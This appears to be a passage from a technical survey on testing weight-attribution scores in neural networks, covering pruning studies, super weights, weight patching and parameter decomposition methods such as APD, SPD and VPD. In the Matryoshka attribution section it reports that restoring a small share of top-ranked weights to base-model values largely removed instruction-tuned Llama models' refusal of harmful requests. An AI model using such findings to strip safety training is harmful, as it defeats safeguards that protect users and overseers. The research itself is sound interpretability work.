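A removal or replacement score predicts the effect of changing weights, so the direct test is to change them and run the network again. Doing this for every weight of a large network is too slow, so researchers test small networks, samples of weights, or groups such as all the weights of one neuron. They then need a way to compare the scores with the measured effects.

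### Measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete orderings. Each weight has one rank by score and another by measured effect. If d_i is the difference between the two ranks of weight i, and no two of the n weights tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the orderings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average for a random order. The formula uses only ranks, so a score that is always a hundred times too small can still have a correlation of 1.

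Top-set overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring weights that are also among the k weights with the largest measured effects. It doesn't depend on how the lower-ranked weights are ordered. A random ranking of n weights gives an overlap of k/n on average.

Rank correlation and the overlap between top-ranked sets can disagree sharply. Suppose a score orders 1,000 weights correctly, except that it swaps the top ten with the next ten. The rank correlation is 0.99999, but the true and predicted top-ten sets have no weights in common. The swap is a serious error only if the effects of the two groups differ a lot, and neither measure takes effect size into account.

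A removal curve tests groups of weights. The researcher removes weights in order of score and measures the quality of the output as more are removed. If the scores are accurate, quality should fall late when the lowest-scoring weights are removed first and early when the highest-scoring ones are. Because weights interact, the effect of removing several does not always equal the sum of their individual effects, so a curve can look poor even when each weight's score is correct. Retraining between removals makes the curve harder to interpret, as it did for Optimal Brain Damage.

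All three measures need baselines. The most useful random baseline removes the same number of weights from each layer as score-based removal does. Otherwise, a score can beat random removal just because it ranks the right layers highly. The other standard baseline ranks weights by absolute value, which requires no backward pass. A gradient-based score that does not beat it therefore has little practical value.

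### Early pruning tests

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2017) compared scores with the measured effects of removal in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They studied image networks in which each learned filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. They trained one such network, VGG-16, further to recognise 200 species of birds, then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn and recorded the change in loss.

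Their score multiplies a map's activations by the derivatives of the loss with respect to them. In a ReLU network, a unit's activation score equals the total removal score of its incoming weights, so the map's score is also a score for the filter that produces it. They took the absolute value of each example's score before averaging, so that positive and negative scores would not cancel.

Within a layer, the new score's average rank correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for the size of the weights. Across all layers ranked together, the new score's correlation dropped to 0.14. Dividing each layer's scores by their root sum of squares brought it back to 0.73. The raw scores thus ranked filters well within a layer but poorly across layers.

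The 2019 follow-up, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, reports a correlation above 93% between its scores and a reliable estimate of true importance, for modern networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing 30% of the parameters of a 101-layer network cut its computation by 40% and, after further training, lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. The correlation is more relevant to attribution. Both studies removed whole filters, and a filter's score can be accurate even when the scores of its individual weights are not, because their errors may partly cancel.

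In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2019) scored individual weights before training. They computed the absolute value of each weight times its gradient on one batch of examples, deleted the lowest-scoring weights and trained the rest. They removed 97% of the parameters from an image network with 15 million, and after training it had an error of 8.0% on the CIFAR-10 image set, compared with 8.3% for the full network.

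This is weaker evidence than it seems that the score finds the right weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, the follow-up study that Tanaka and colleagues discuss. They kept the number of surviving weights in each layer but shuffled their positions within it. For SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, accuracy after training stayed the same or improved. Drawing new initial values for the surviving weights made no difference to accuracy.

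The shuffled network is the random baseline with matched layers, and SNIP did not beat it. SNIP's benefit, like SynFlow's, came from how many weights it kept in each layer. Shuffling did reduce accuracy when Frankle and colleagues pruned trained networks by weight size. The SNIP result shows that the output's dependence on a weight before training does little to predict whether the network will need that connection afterwards. The untrained network's output may well depend on the weights that w g scores highly.

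### Copying weights between two models

Sun and colleagues checked their replacement score against exact replacement in three pairs of Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and its instruction-trained version. They wanted to find which of the weights changed by this training make the model obey an instruction such as writing only in capital letters.

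A single logit is a poor target here because the model has to keep obeying over many tokens, so the researchers used an internal signal instead.

1. They ran the trained model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. The average difference between its internal states at one position gives a direction v.
2. They found the layer at which adding v to the base model's state best restored the instructed behaviour.
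3. The target F is the similarity between a model's state at that layer and v.
4. They copied one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and measured how much of the gap in F this closed.

The exact score of a component is therefore the average over inputs of

(F(base with copied weights) − F(base)) / (F(trained) − F(base))

A score of 1 means the copied weights alone restore the whole signal. For a neuron, the copy includes the outgoing weights and both sets of incoming weights. For an attention head, it includes only the query and output weights, because in some models several heads share key and value weights. The test can therefore miss changes that training made to those shared weights.

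The first-order approximation uses the component's summed replacement score as the numerator, so one backward pass through the base model is enough to score every component for a given input. The table compares the two methods' top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons, with results averaged over six instructions.

| Model | Overlap, heads | Time, exact and first-order | Overlap, neurons | Time, exact and first-order |
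|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 66.0% | 385 s and 4 s | 80.1% | 25 hours and 6 s |
| 8B | 67.5% | 1,100 s and 5 s | 53.3% | 5.6 days and 5 s |
| 13B | 66.0% | 3,097 s and 16 s | 49.0% | 20.4 days and 28 s |

A random ranking would give an overlap of a few per cent for heads and about 1% or less for neurons, so the first-order score does better than chance. It also makes the neuron analysis practical, since exact replacement on the 13B model took about 1.77 million seconds on three graphics cards, roughly 63,000 times as long as the approximation. There is little reason to approximate for heads, because the exact test takes less than an hour even on the largest model.

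The fall in neuron overlap on larger models is harder to interpret because the top 1,000 neurons are a smaller share of a larger model, which makes the cut-off stricter. Many of the neurons the approximation missed may also be ranked just below the cut-off, and the overlap would be the same if the approximation had ranked them far too low. The comparison also doesn't include a ranking by the size of the weight change, which would show how much the gradient adds.

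Sun and colleagues confirm the leading candidates by exact replacement. This removes neurons that scored too high, but it misses any that scored too low to make the shortlist. On the 13B model, a shortlist of 1,000 would leave out about half of the true top 1,000. A longer shortlist would recover some of them but would require testing more neurons by exact replacement.

### Copied weights and copied activations

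Activation patching can produce very different results even when it seems to test the same thing. In their version, Sun and colleagues run both models on the same prompt and replace one component's activation in the base model with the corresponding activation from the trained model.

Suppose a model computes h = a x and then outputs r = b h. The weight b is 1 in both the base and trained models, while a is 0 in the base model and 1 in the trained one. At x = 1, copying the activation r from the trained model into the base model restores the trained model's output, even though b, the weight that produces r from h, is the same in both. Copying the weight b has no effect, while copying a restores the output. Activation patching finds places the new signal passes through, because an activation carries the effects of everything before it. Weight patching finds the changed weights that create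 the signal.

The results fit this distinction. For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed mainly to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

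They also traced the heads' inputs backwards to find which neurons supply them. On average, weight patching had also directly found 34% to 37% of these neurons. This supports the idea that early neurons create the signal and the heads pass it on. However, the tracing step multiplies weight changes by gradients, as the first-order score does, so the two lists are not fully independent.

The behaviour collapsed abruptly once a fairly small set of the early neurons was disabled, even though no single neuron accounted for it. As with redundant weights, even exact scores for single neurons cannot predict such a collapse.

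The pattern of early neurons and middle heads recurred across all six instructions, but the top components overlapped little. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction, recovery was usually strongest for that instruction. A ranking for one kind of instruction therefore doesn't apply to instruction-following in general. They chose these six because the other instructions in their test set gave directions too weak to use as a target, so the pattern may not hold for those.

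Restoring only the top 5% of heads and neurons in the base models recovered a substantial part of the instructed behaviour, and the components identified by weight patching did better than those identified by activation patching. The scores also determined how much of each expert model to include when merging several into one. Merging a coding model and an instruction-following model this way gave 54.0% on the instruction benchmark, compared with 40.3% for plain averaging. The method had the best average result in three of four mergers.

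When weights are scored by comparing two checkpoints, a weight that is the same in both gets a score of zero, however much the behaviour depends on it. The method finds the weights that account for the difference between the models, and these may be a small part of the weights the behaviour depends on.

### Collapse after removing a few thousand weights

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score every weight by

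WAG = −w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on a task. This is the first-order estimate of how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that pruning methods have long used the product but give it another interpretation. They prove that it measures sensitivity to proportional changes, so that increasing a weight by 1% raises the loss by about −0.01 times its WAG score.

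One study ranked the attention and feedforward weights of three language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, scoring them on two coding benchmarks, a maths benchmark and a commonsense benchmark. It then set the weights at one end of the ranking to zero and measured the share of correct answers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought this share close to zero on most of the benchmarks.

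For comparison, they removed the same number of weights chosen by gradient or by weight value, taking the highest, the lowest or the largest in absolute value. Neither baseline consistently caused collapse. In one example, they removed 8,000 weights from a 4-billion-parameter model and asked it to divide $20 among four children. When they removed the weights with the largest absolute WAG, the model repeated one child's name endlessly. All six baseline versions gave the right answer.

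The collapse test has no random baseline, but this matters less than usual because choosing weights at random would probably cause even less damage than choosing the largest ones. The lack of a layer-matched comparison is more serious. Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, and the test does not show how much of the damage comes from their being in those layers and how much from the choice of weights within them.

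Removing the weights at either end of the ranking made the models collapse. This is what the most positive scores predict, since they mark weights whose removal should raise the loss. The most negative scores predict that removal will lower the loss, so for that half of the extreme weights, the scores were right that removal would matter but wrong about the direction.

The one-weight network from earlier shows how this can happen. Its loss is 0.5 (w − 2)². If training stops slightly past the minimum, at w = 2.1, the gradient is 0.1 and WAG is −0.21, which predicts that removing the weight will lower the loss by 0.21. Setting w to zero actually raises the loss by 1.995. Near a minimum, the sign of the gradient depends on which side of the minimum training stopped, while the effect of removal depends mainly on the curvature of the loss.

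Curvature may also explain why the absolute score works as well as it does. If training leaves the weights at roughly similar distances from their best values, the remaining gradients will be largest where the loss curves most, and the absolute value of w g would act as a crude second-order score. The proofs cover only small proportional changes, so they can't settle this for removal, which is a change of 100%.

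A second experiment made smaller changes and did include a random baseline. Datta and colleagues kept 5% or 10% of the weight groups in each matrix at 16-bit precision and rounded the others to 4 bits. The table gives the average share of coding problems solved for each method of choosing the 16-bit groups.

| Choice of protected groups | 3B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.2% | 52.3% |
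| Weight size | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon score | 34.8% | 52.4% |
| Absolute WAG | 35.2% | 53.3% |

On the smaller model, WAG clearly beat both random choice and weight size. It performed about as well as the second-order score, with a difference of 0.4 points that is well within the standard error of 1.6. On the larger model, all four methods performed similarly. The evidence therefore supports w g as a useful low-compute score for language models, but not as a clear improvement over second-order methods.

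### Super weights

Methods that don't use gradients can also find weights whose removal destroys a language model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that removing a single weight can make a model unable to generate text. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to the level of guessing.

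They located these super weights from the activations in a single forward pass. The last matrix in a feedforward block computes each output as a sum of products, y_j = Σ W_jk x_k. In some layers, one output is enormous, and nearly all of it comes from one product in which both the input and the weight are unusually large. The index of that output gives the row j and the index of that input gives the column k, which together identify the weight W_jk.

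Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set published super weights to zero in five models. The accuracy column shows scores on a science quiz with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
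| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → too large to represent | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → too large to represent | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in the same type of matrix in five other models, and almost nothing changed. One of these models had larger top weights than OLMo-1B, so size alone does not make a weight critical. The researchers also conclude that super weights are not universal, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because they did not search the five models for activation spikes and may have removed the wrong weights.

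Across 1,000 text samples in OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes every time, so a super weight's position depends on the model and not on the prompt.

A first-order score could easily miss such a weight. Suppose the weight produces an activation of 100 beside another activation of 1, and the next step divides both by the length of the vector, so the small activation becomes 0.01. Removing the weight reduces the length to 1, and the small activation becomes 1, a rise of 0.99. The first-order estimate of this rise is 0.01, about a hundred times too small, because a small change to an activation that dominates the length barely changes the result. Datta and colleagues do not compare their high-scoring weights with known super weights, so it is unclear how much this problem affects their ranking.

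### What collapse shows about a weight

A model may fail at arithmetic after a weight is removed either because the weight stores arithmetic or because every output depends on it. Datta and colleagues measured each collapse on the same task that had supplied the gradients, which cannot distinguish the two cases. In one of their examples, the pruned model repeated a name endlessly, which suggests that text generation had broken down in general. In another, it wrote fluently but divided the money among three children instead of four, which looks more like a specific error. A better test would remove the weights found on maths problems and check whether the model can still write code.

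*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers one explanation of how a weight can be essential without storing anything specific. The paper describes LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in gaps instead of writing from left to right. One of the model's activations is very large at every position in the text, up to five times the next largest outlier. Removing it reduces the model to repeating tokens whatever the prompt, while removing the largest activation channel in Llama-3.1-8B lowers accuracy only slightly. The paper compares the activation in LLaDA to a learned constant bias.

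Later layers have adapted to such a constant, so deleting it disturbs their inputs on every prompt. The collapse shows that they rely on the constant, but a constant cannot carry information about a particular prompt. Replacing the activation with its average value, rather than zero, would test whether the activation also carries such information. If the output stays the same, the model depends only on the activation's average value.

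Super weights in ordinary language models may have a somewhat more definite role. According to Graphcore's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary of the original work, they suppress the probabilities of common words and punctuation such as "the", "and" and the full stop. Even so, they play this role in nearly every sentence the model writes, and finding it required examining the output probabilities as well as removing the weights.

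An informal experiment, *Superweight Surgery*, suggests that other weights can take over the role of a super weight after a small change to the model. The experimenter deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B, then trained a small patch to one row of weights, which recovered around 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread the deleted weight's function over other weights rather than restoring the weight itself.

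A critical weight may also be a poor one to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super-weight positions in OLMo-1B and froze everything else. Accuracy on the science quiz fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 random positions in the same matrices raised it to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once. A weight is hard to adjust for one task if small changes to it disturb every output, so a large removal effect is not evidence that the weight is the right one to edit.

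### Rankings learned from changed networks

The methods described so far compute a score and then test it by changing the network, whereas *Matryoshka attribution* learns the score from the changed networks. It takes two checkpoints with weights w and w′ and gives every weight, or group of weights, a score s_i that starts at zero. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a number k at random between 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of scores.
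2. Turn the scores into mixing proportions α_i = σ(s_i + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c is the number that makes the proportions add up to k.
3. Set each weight to w_i + α_i (w_i′ − w_i), run this mixed network and compute a loss.
4. Backpropagate the loss to the scores and adjust them to reduce it.

As k grows, every proportion rises, and weights with high scores always have larger proportions than weights with low ones. This produces nested sets, like the Russian dolls in the method's name. Because k changes at every step, the same ranking has to work for both small and large sets.

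The link to gradient scores appears in the first step. All the scores are then zero, so every proportion equals t = k/n and the mixed network lies on the straight line between the checkpoints. The sigmoid has a slope of t(1 − t) there. Raising one score also lowers c slightly, which takes a little away from all the other weights. The derivative of the loss L with respect to a score is therefore

∂L/∂s_i = t(1 − t) · [(w_i′ − w_i) g_i − mean of (w_j′ − w_j) g_j over all j]

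where the derivatives g are those of the loss in the mixed network. The bracket is the first-order replacement score minus its average. Averaging over random values of k gives the path-averaged score, with its mean subtracted, described in the previous section.

After the first step, the scores differ and the mixed network leaves the straight line, which lets the method account for redundancy between weights. Suppose the output is min(1, u + v) + z, with all three weights at zero in the first checkpoint and u = 1, v = 0.9 and z = 0.4 in the second. The path-averaged scores for u, v and z are about 0.53, 0.47 and 0.40, so u and v rank highest. However, copying u and v from the second checkpoint into the first gives an output of 1, whereas copying u and z gives 1.4. If the loss rewards a high output, training favours the order u, z, v, because v adds almost nothing once u is nearly in place.

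*Matryoshka attribution* tests its rankings most thoroughly on activations, using a public benchmark of language-model tasks. The benchmark keeps the k top-ranked components as they are and replaces the others with their activations from a different prompt. If D_k is the resulting difference between the logits of two answers, the faithfulness of the ranking at k is

(D_k − D_0) / (D_n − D_0)

and the final score is the area under the curve of this quantity. The learned ranking scored 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

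Keeping every component gives a faithfulness of exactly 1. A score above 1 is possible because a partial set can leave out components that favour the wrong answer, which makes its logit difference larger than the full model's. The measure therefore gives high scores to sets that exaggerate the behaviour as well as sets that reproduce it. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. The paper adds a second measure, which counts how often the right answer has the higher logit and gives small sets more influence. On that measure, the learned ranking was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

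The learned ranking correlated with the rankings from the weaker gradient methods on attention heads but not on feedforward blocks. It correlated better with the rankings from direct replacement and expected gradients. Expected gradients takes the derivative at random points on the line, so its scores equal the path-averaged scores on average.

Expected gradients is also the main method compared with the learned ranking for weights. Both methods used the same loss, so the difference between their results comes from learning the ranking over many steps. In two instruction-tuned Llama models, restoring the top-ranked 1% to 2% of weights to their base-model values largely removed the trained refusal of harmful requests and left most general abilities intact. Expected gradients preserved those abilities less well. The smaller model's score on school maths problems fell from 29.5% to 10.5% with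 expected gradients, but only to 28.5% with the learned ranking. The larger model's maths scores were close, at 76.5% with expected gradients and 79.5% with the learned ranking, but its scores on a test of following instructions were 47.5% and 71.7%.

These results are direct evidence about groups of weights, because they come from running the changed models. They are weaker evidence about individual weights, because the method scored whole rows of each weight matrix. The main comparison also doesn't include a ranking by the size of the weight change, so it is unclear how much either method improves on that simpler rule.

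## Tests on networks whose relevant weights are known

The effect of removing a weight can be hard to interpret, because the removal may also damage performance on other tasks, and other weights may make up for the loss of one that matters. If researchers already know which weights carry out a computation, they can check a method's answer directly by counting the weights it misses and the weights it wrongly includes.

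Researchers can get a network whose relevant weights are known in two ways. They can train a toy network, a small network whose task is simple enough that they can work out how its weights solve it. They can also take a large network and train only a few chosen weights to store a new piece of information. The first method relies on the researchers understanding the toy network correctly. The second shows only where training stored the new information, and the output can depend on other weights too.

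### Splitting a network into components

A weight can take part in several computations, each of which can use weights in several layers. Braun and colleagues therefore score parameter components instead of single weights. A parameter component is a vector with one number for every weight in the network, and the components add up to the network's weights. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), looks for components such that the network uses only a few of them for each input.

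The four-weight network from the first section has a natural decomposition of this kind. Its weights (a, b, c, d) = (2, −1, 3, 4) are the sum of (2, 0, 3, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 4). The first component alone gives the same output as the full network at x = 1, which is 6, and the second alone gives the same output at x = −1, which is 4.

APD uses gradients to estimate which components an input needs. Removing component P_c lowers each weight w_i by P_ci, so the first-order estimate of the fall in an output f_o is the sum of P_ci ∂f_o/∂w_i over all the weights. A network with d outputs has d such estimates, and APD takes their root mean square:

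A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i P_ci ∂f_o/∂w_i )² )

In the example, the two components score 12 and 0 at x = 1, and 0 and 8 at x = −1. The non-zero scores are double the actual falls of 6 and 4, because each adds up scores from two layers. The error doesn't matter here because APD uses only the ranking.

The components start out random, and each training step improves them.

1. APD runs the original network on a batch of inputs and scores every component for every input, which takes one backward pass per output.
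2. It keeps the highest-scoring components, a fixed number k per input on average, and runs the network with only the sum of those components as its weights.
3. It adjusts the components to reduce three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the sum of all the components and the network's weights. The minimality loss measures how far the output in step 2 is from the original output. The simplicity loss penalises high rank in the active components. A rank-1 matrix responds to one pattern of incoming activations and produces one pattern of outgoing ones, and the rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it. Since rank has no useful derivative, APD instead penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power between 0 and 1.

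Braun and colleagues derive these losses from the principle that the best description of the data is the shortest. For each input, naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and each unit of rank takes another α bits. With C = 1,024 and α = 16, two active components of rank 1 take 2 · (10 + 16) = 52 bits. Merging them into one component of rank 2 reduces this to 10 + 32 = 42 bits, but an input that needs only one of the two then takes 42 bits instead of 26. Merging therefore shortens the description on average only if more than about 62% of the inputs that need at least one of the two need both. The user chooses α, and so partly decides what counts as a single mechanism.

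The first two losses can be zero even for the wrong components. The four weights are also the sum of (1, 0, 6, 0), (0, −2, 0, 2) and (1, 1, −3, 2). The first has the highest score at x = 1 and gives the right output of 6 by itself. The second does the same at x = −1, with an output of 4. But neither matches the weights the network uses, and the third is the remainder. Removing only the second component reveals the problem, because the output at x = 1 rises from 6 to 8 even though that input supposedly doesn't need it.

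Braun and colleagues describe this loophole and close it with a stricter definition. If an input does not need certain components, removing them wholly or partly, in any combination, must leave the output unchanged. APD does not test this directly and relies on the gradient scores instead. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also train the hidden activations to match those of the original network. That would rule out the wrong components in the example, because the first hidden activation at x = 1 would be 1 instead of 2.

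### Three toy networks

The first toy network reconstructs its input from a narrow hidden layer. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and the smaller of its two versions has five inputs and two hidden activations. Usually only a few inputs are non-zero at once, so the network can store all five in superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions. Each column of W encodes one input as a direction in the plane, and the five columns form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring columns have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so an active input also raises its neighbours' values before the ReLU, but a negative bias keeps their outputs at zero.

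When a single input is active, the network needs only that input's column, and each column is one mechanism. Standard matrix decompositions cannot find all five, because a matrix with two rows splits into at most two pieces. APD found all five directions almost exactly, as well as the 40 in a larger version with ten hidden activations. Its components were about a tenth too short in the smaller network and slightly closer to the right length in the larger one. APD succeeded on the smaller network only when Braun and colleagues took the gradients from the network built from the learned components instead of the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere.

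The second toy network has only 50 neurons but must return x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each of its 100 inputs. It spreads each function over several neurons, so no neuron is dedicated to a single function. APD found components that each computed one of the 100 functions, using the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components because some "died" during training, after which no input activated them.

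They then removed random halves of the components. The output usually changed only slightly if they kept the components belonging to the active inputs, but the error was much larger if they removed those too. There were exceptions because some components also helped compute a second function.

In the third toy network, the 50 neurons are in two layers of 25. APD again found components for the individual functions, and each component included weights from both layers. More components than before handled two functions instead of one.

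These results show that gradient scores can guide a search to the right mechanisms, even when the mechanisms share neurons or cross layers. However, Braun and colleagues often had to adjust APD's settings extensively before it found the right solution, which they could recognise because they knew what to expect. Researchers studying a network with unknown mechanisms would have no known solution to guide these adjustments.

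The toy networks also leave many known weaknesses of first-order scores untested. They have no attention or normalisation, and at most two layers of neurons. Braun and colleagues warn that a saturated softmax would make the scores inaccurate, and suggest path-averaged scores as one possible replacement.

### Random partial removal instead of gradients

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient scores with learned predictions. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank 1. During training, it removes these subcomponents by random amounts instead of estimating the effect of removing them.

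1. For each subcomponent, a very small separate network predicts its importance g, a number between 0 and 1, from how strongly the current activations match the pattern it responds to.
2. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and intact, one with g = 0.95 can lose at most 5%, and one with g = 1 stays as it is.
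3. SPD runs the network with these altered weights and compares the output with the original one.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions to bring the two outputs closer together, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero.

The penalty lowers the importance of a subcomponent until removing it starts to damage the output. SPD draws new random numbers at every step, so training samples many combinations of partial removals. The wrong decomposition of the four-weight network would fail this test, because removing just half of its third component changes the output at x = 1 so it is no longer 6.

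SPD still uses backpropagation to train the subcomponents and the predictions, but it computes the gradients on networks with altered weights and doesn't use them as the importance score. This lets SPD detect redundancy that the ordinary gradient misses. In the earlier example min(1, u + v), both derivatives are zero, but the output stays the same under every allowed removal only if the two importances add up to at least 1.

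The table compares the two methods on the first toy network. A cosine of 1 means the recovered columns point in the right directions, and a length ratio of 1 means they have the right length.

| Network | APD: cosine, length ratio | SPD: cosine, length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden activations | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden activations | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
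| 5 and 2, with added identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 and 10, with added identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

In the last two rows, the network has an extra matrix in the middle that passes the hidden activations on unchanged. The network uses this matrix on almost every input, unlike the columns of W. For the smaller version, the correct decomposition has five subcomponents for the columns and two for the identity matrix, which needs two because it has rank 2. SPD found these seven and left its spare subcomponents close to zero.

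Bushnaq and colleagues also extended the third toy network to three layers, with 51 neurons in total and 102 functions. APD struggled with networks deeper than two layers. SPD recovered the functions in the three-layer network, although its results on the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random starting values. After SPD has run, someone still has to group the subcomponents into full mechanisms, which was easy here only because Bushnaq and colleagues knew the mechanisms in advance.

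On the second toy network, APD and SPD decomposed the matrix of outgoing weights differently. APD split it into about 100 pieces, one per function, and Braun and colleagues took this to be correct. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are all active together whichever input is on, which makes the whole matrix one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure which answer to expect, and now consider SPD's correct. They may well be right, since SPD's version reproduces the network's computations more cleanly. But the outgoing weights cannot count as an independent test of SPD, because the answer now considered correct came partly from SPD.

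### Which failures came from the gradients

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several reasons why SPD works better than APD. Inaccurate gradient scores are only one of them, and the others concern APD's settings and how much computation it needs.

APD uses a lot of memory because each component has as many numbers as the weights being decomposed. In the second toy network, APD decomposes two matrices of 50,000 weights each, so every component contains 100,000 numbers. A rank-1 subcomponent of one of these matrices is the product of a vector of 50 numbers and a vector of 1,000, so it needs only 1,050. In the worst case, APD's memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, and more accurate gradients would not change this.

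A separate problem is that k has to match the number of mechanisms that a typical input uses, which nobody knows in advance for a realistic network. If k is too high, APD activates more components than the input needs and spreads one function over several of them. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the division of the outgoing matrix into 100 pieces to a badly chosen k, and the difficulty with deeper networks to APD's general sensitivity to its settings.

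The simplicity loss probably makes the components too short, because it penalises large singular values as well as high rank. SPD needs no such loss, since its subcomponents already have rank 1. It penalises the importance values instead, which set how far a subcomponent may shrink during a test but not how large it is.

Inaccurate gradients could make these problems worse. APD trains only the components it selects, so a component that wrongly gets a low score does not receive the training that might correct it, and the component selected in its place learns its function. SPD avoids this problem because even a subcomponent with an importance of zero is usually present to some degree and still receives training.

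This explanation is plausible, but the toy results do not isolate it. SPD changed the size of the components, how they are selected, the simplicity loss and the importance score all at once, so its success cannot show how much the gradients contributed to the failure. The failure on the networks with an added identity matrix could have any of these causes.

A clearer experiment would keep APD as it is and replace only the gradient scores with scores measured by actually removing each component. This would be practical on the second toy network, where removing each of the 130 components in turn takes 130 forward passes per input. The gradient scores take 100 backward passes, one for each output. If APD still failed with exact scores for single removals, the main cause would be something other than error in the gradient scores.

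### Removal chosen to do the most damage

Random removal can miss harmful combinations. Suppose a method labels 100 components as unnecessary for an input, but 50 of them each add 0.1 to a logit and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Multiplying each component by its own random number between 0 and 1 changes the logit by less than 0.6 about 95% of the time, but removing only the 50 that add to the logit lowers it by 5.

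*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary to SPD to find such combinations. The method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), still predicts importances and tests random removals. It also uses gradient ascent to find the multipliers between g and 1 that change the output most, and trains the subcomponents to keep the output right under those multipliers. The aim is for any set of subcomponents to give the right output as long as it includes those needed for the input. Two subcomponents that cancel each other therefore both count as needed, even though removing the pair would change nothing.

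VPD also puts the part of each weight matrix that its subcomponents fail to reproduce into a remainder, which it always treats as removable. It adds another penalty to discourage subcomponents that many inputs need. A rank-1 matrix can do two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming activations match its pattern and another when they match the opposite pattern, and this penalty encourages VPD to separate them.

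Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 attention and feedforward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 (2.1%) at each position in a text.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition and without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training run that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

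| Weights in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed subcomponents, the loss is 0.23 higher than with the original weights, so the typical probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower. That is close to the original for such a small share of the subcomponents. But the last column shows that the difference matters, since a model's final improvements in loss take long and expensive training.

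The decomposition fails the strict condition that any combination of unneeded subcomponents can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the altered and original predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. The search was limited to the same removal choices for all 128 texts in the test, and choosing separately for each text could do at least as much damage.

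Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such an adversary would not necessarily be desirable, and they describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more. The importances are therefore better evidence about ordinary removals than about the most damaging ones.

They also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a layer with a simpler one in which only a few units are active at a time. With each method's usual training, VPD lost less accuracy at the same level of sparsity, and this held for three ways of counting active parts. When they trained both methods towards the same goals, VPD was no longer better in every comparison, but its performance dropped less when they evaluated it on a goal it had not been trained for.

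Unlike the toy models, this language model has no known correct decomposition to check the results against. These figures show that a small set of subcomponents is nearly enough to reproduce the output, but a different set might do equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues call accurate reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. As further evidence, they report that many subcomponents respond to recognisable categories of text, and that they changed one of the model's behaviours by editing its weights by hand.

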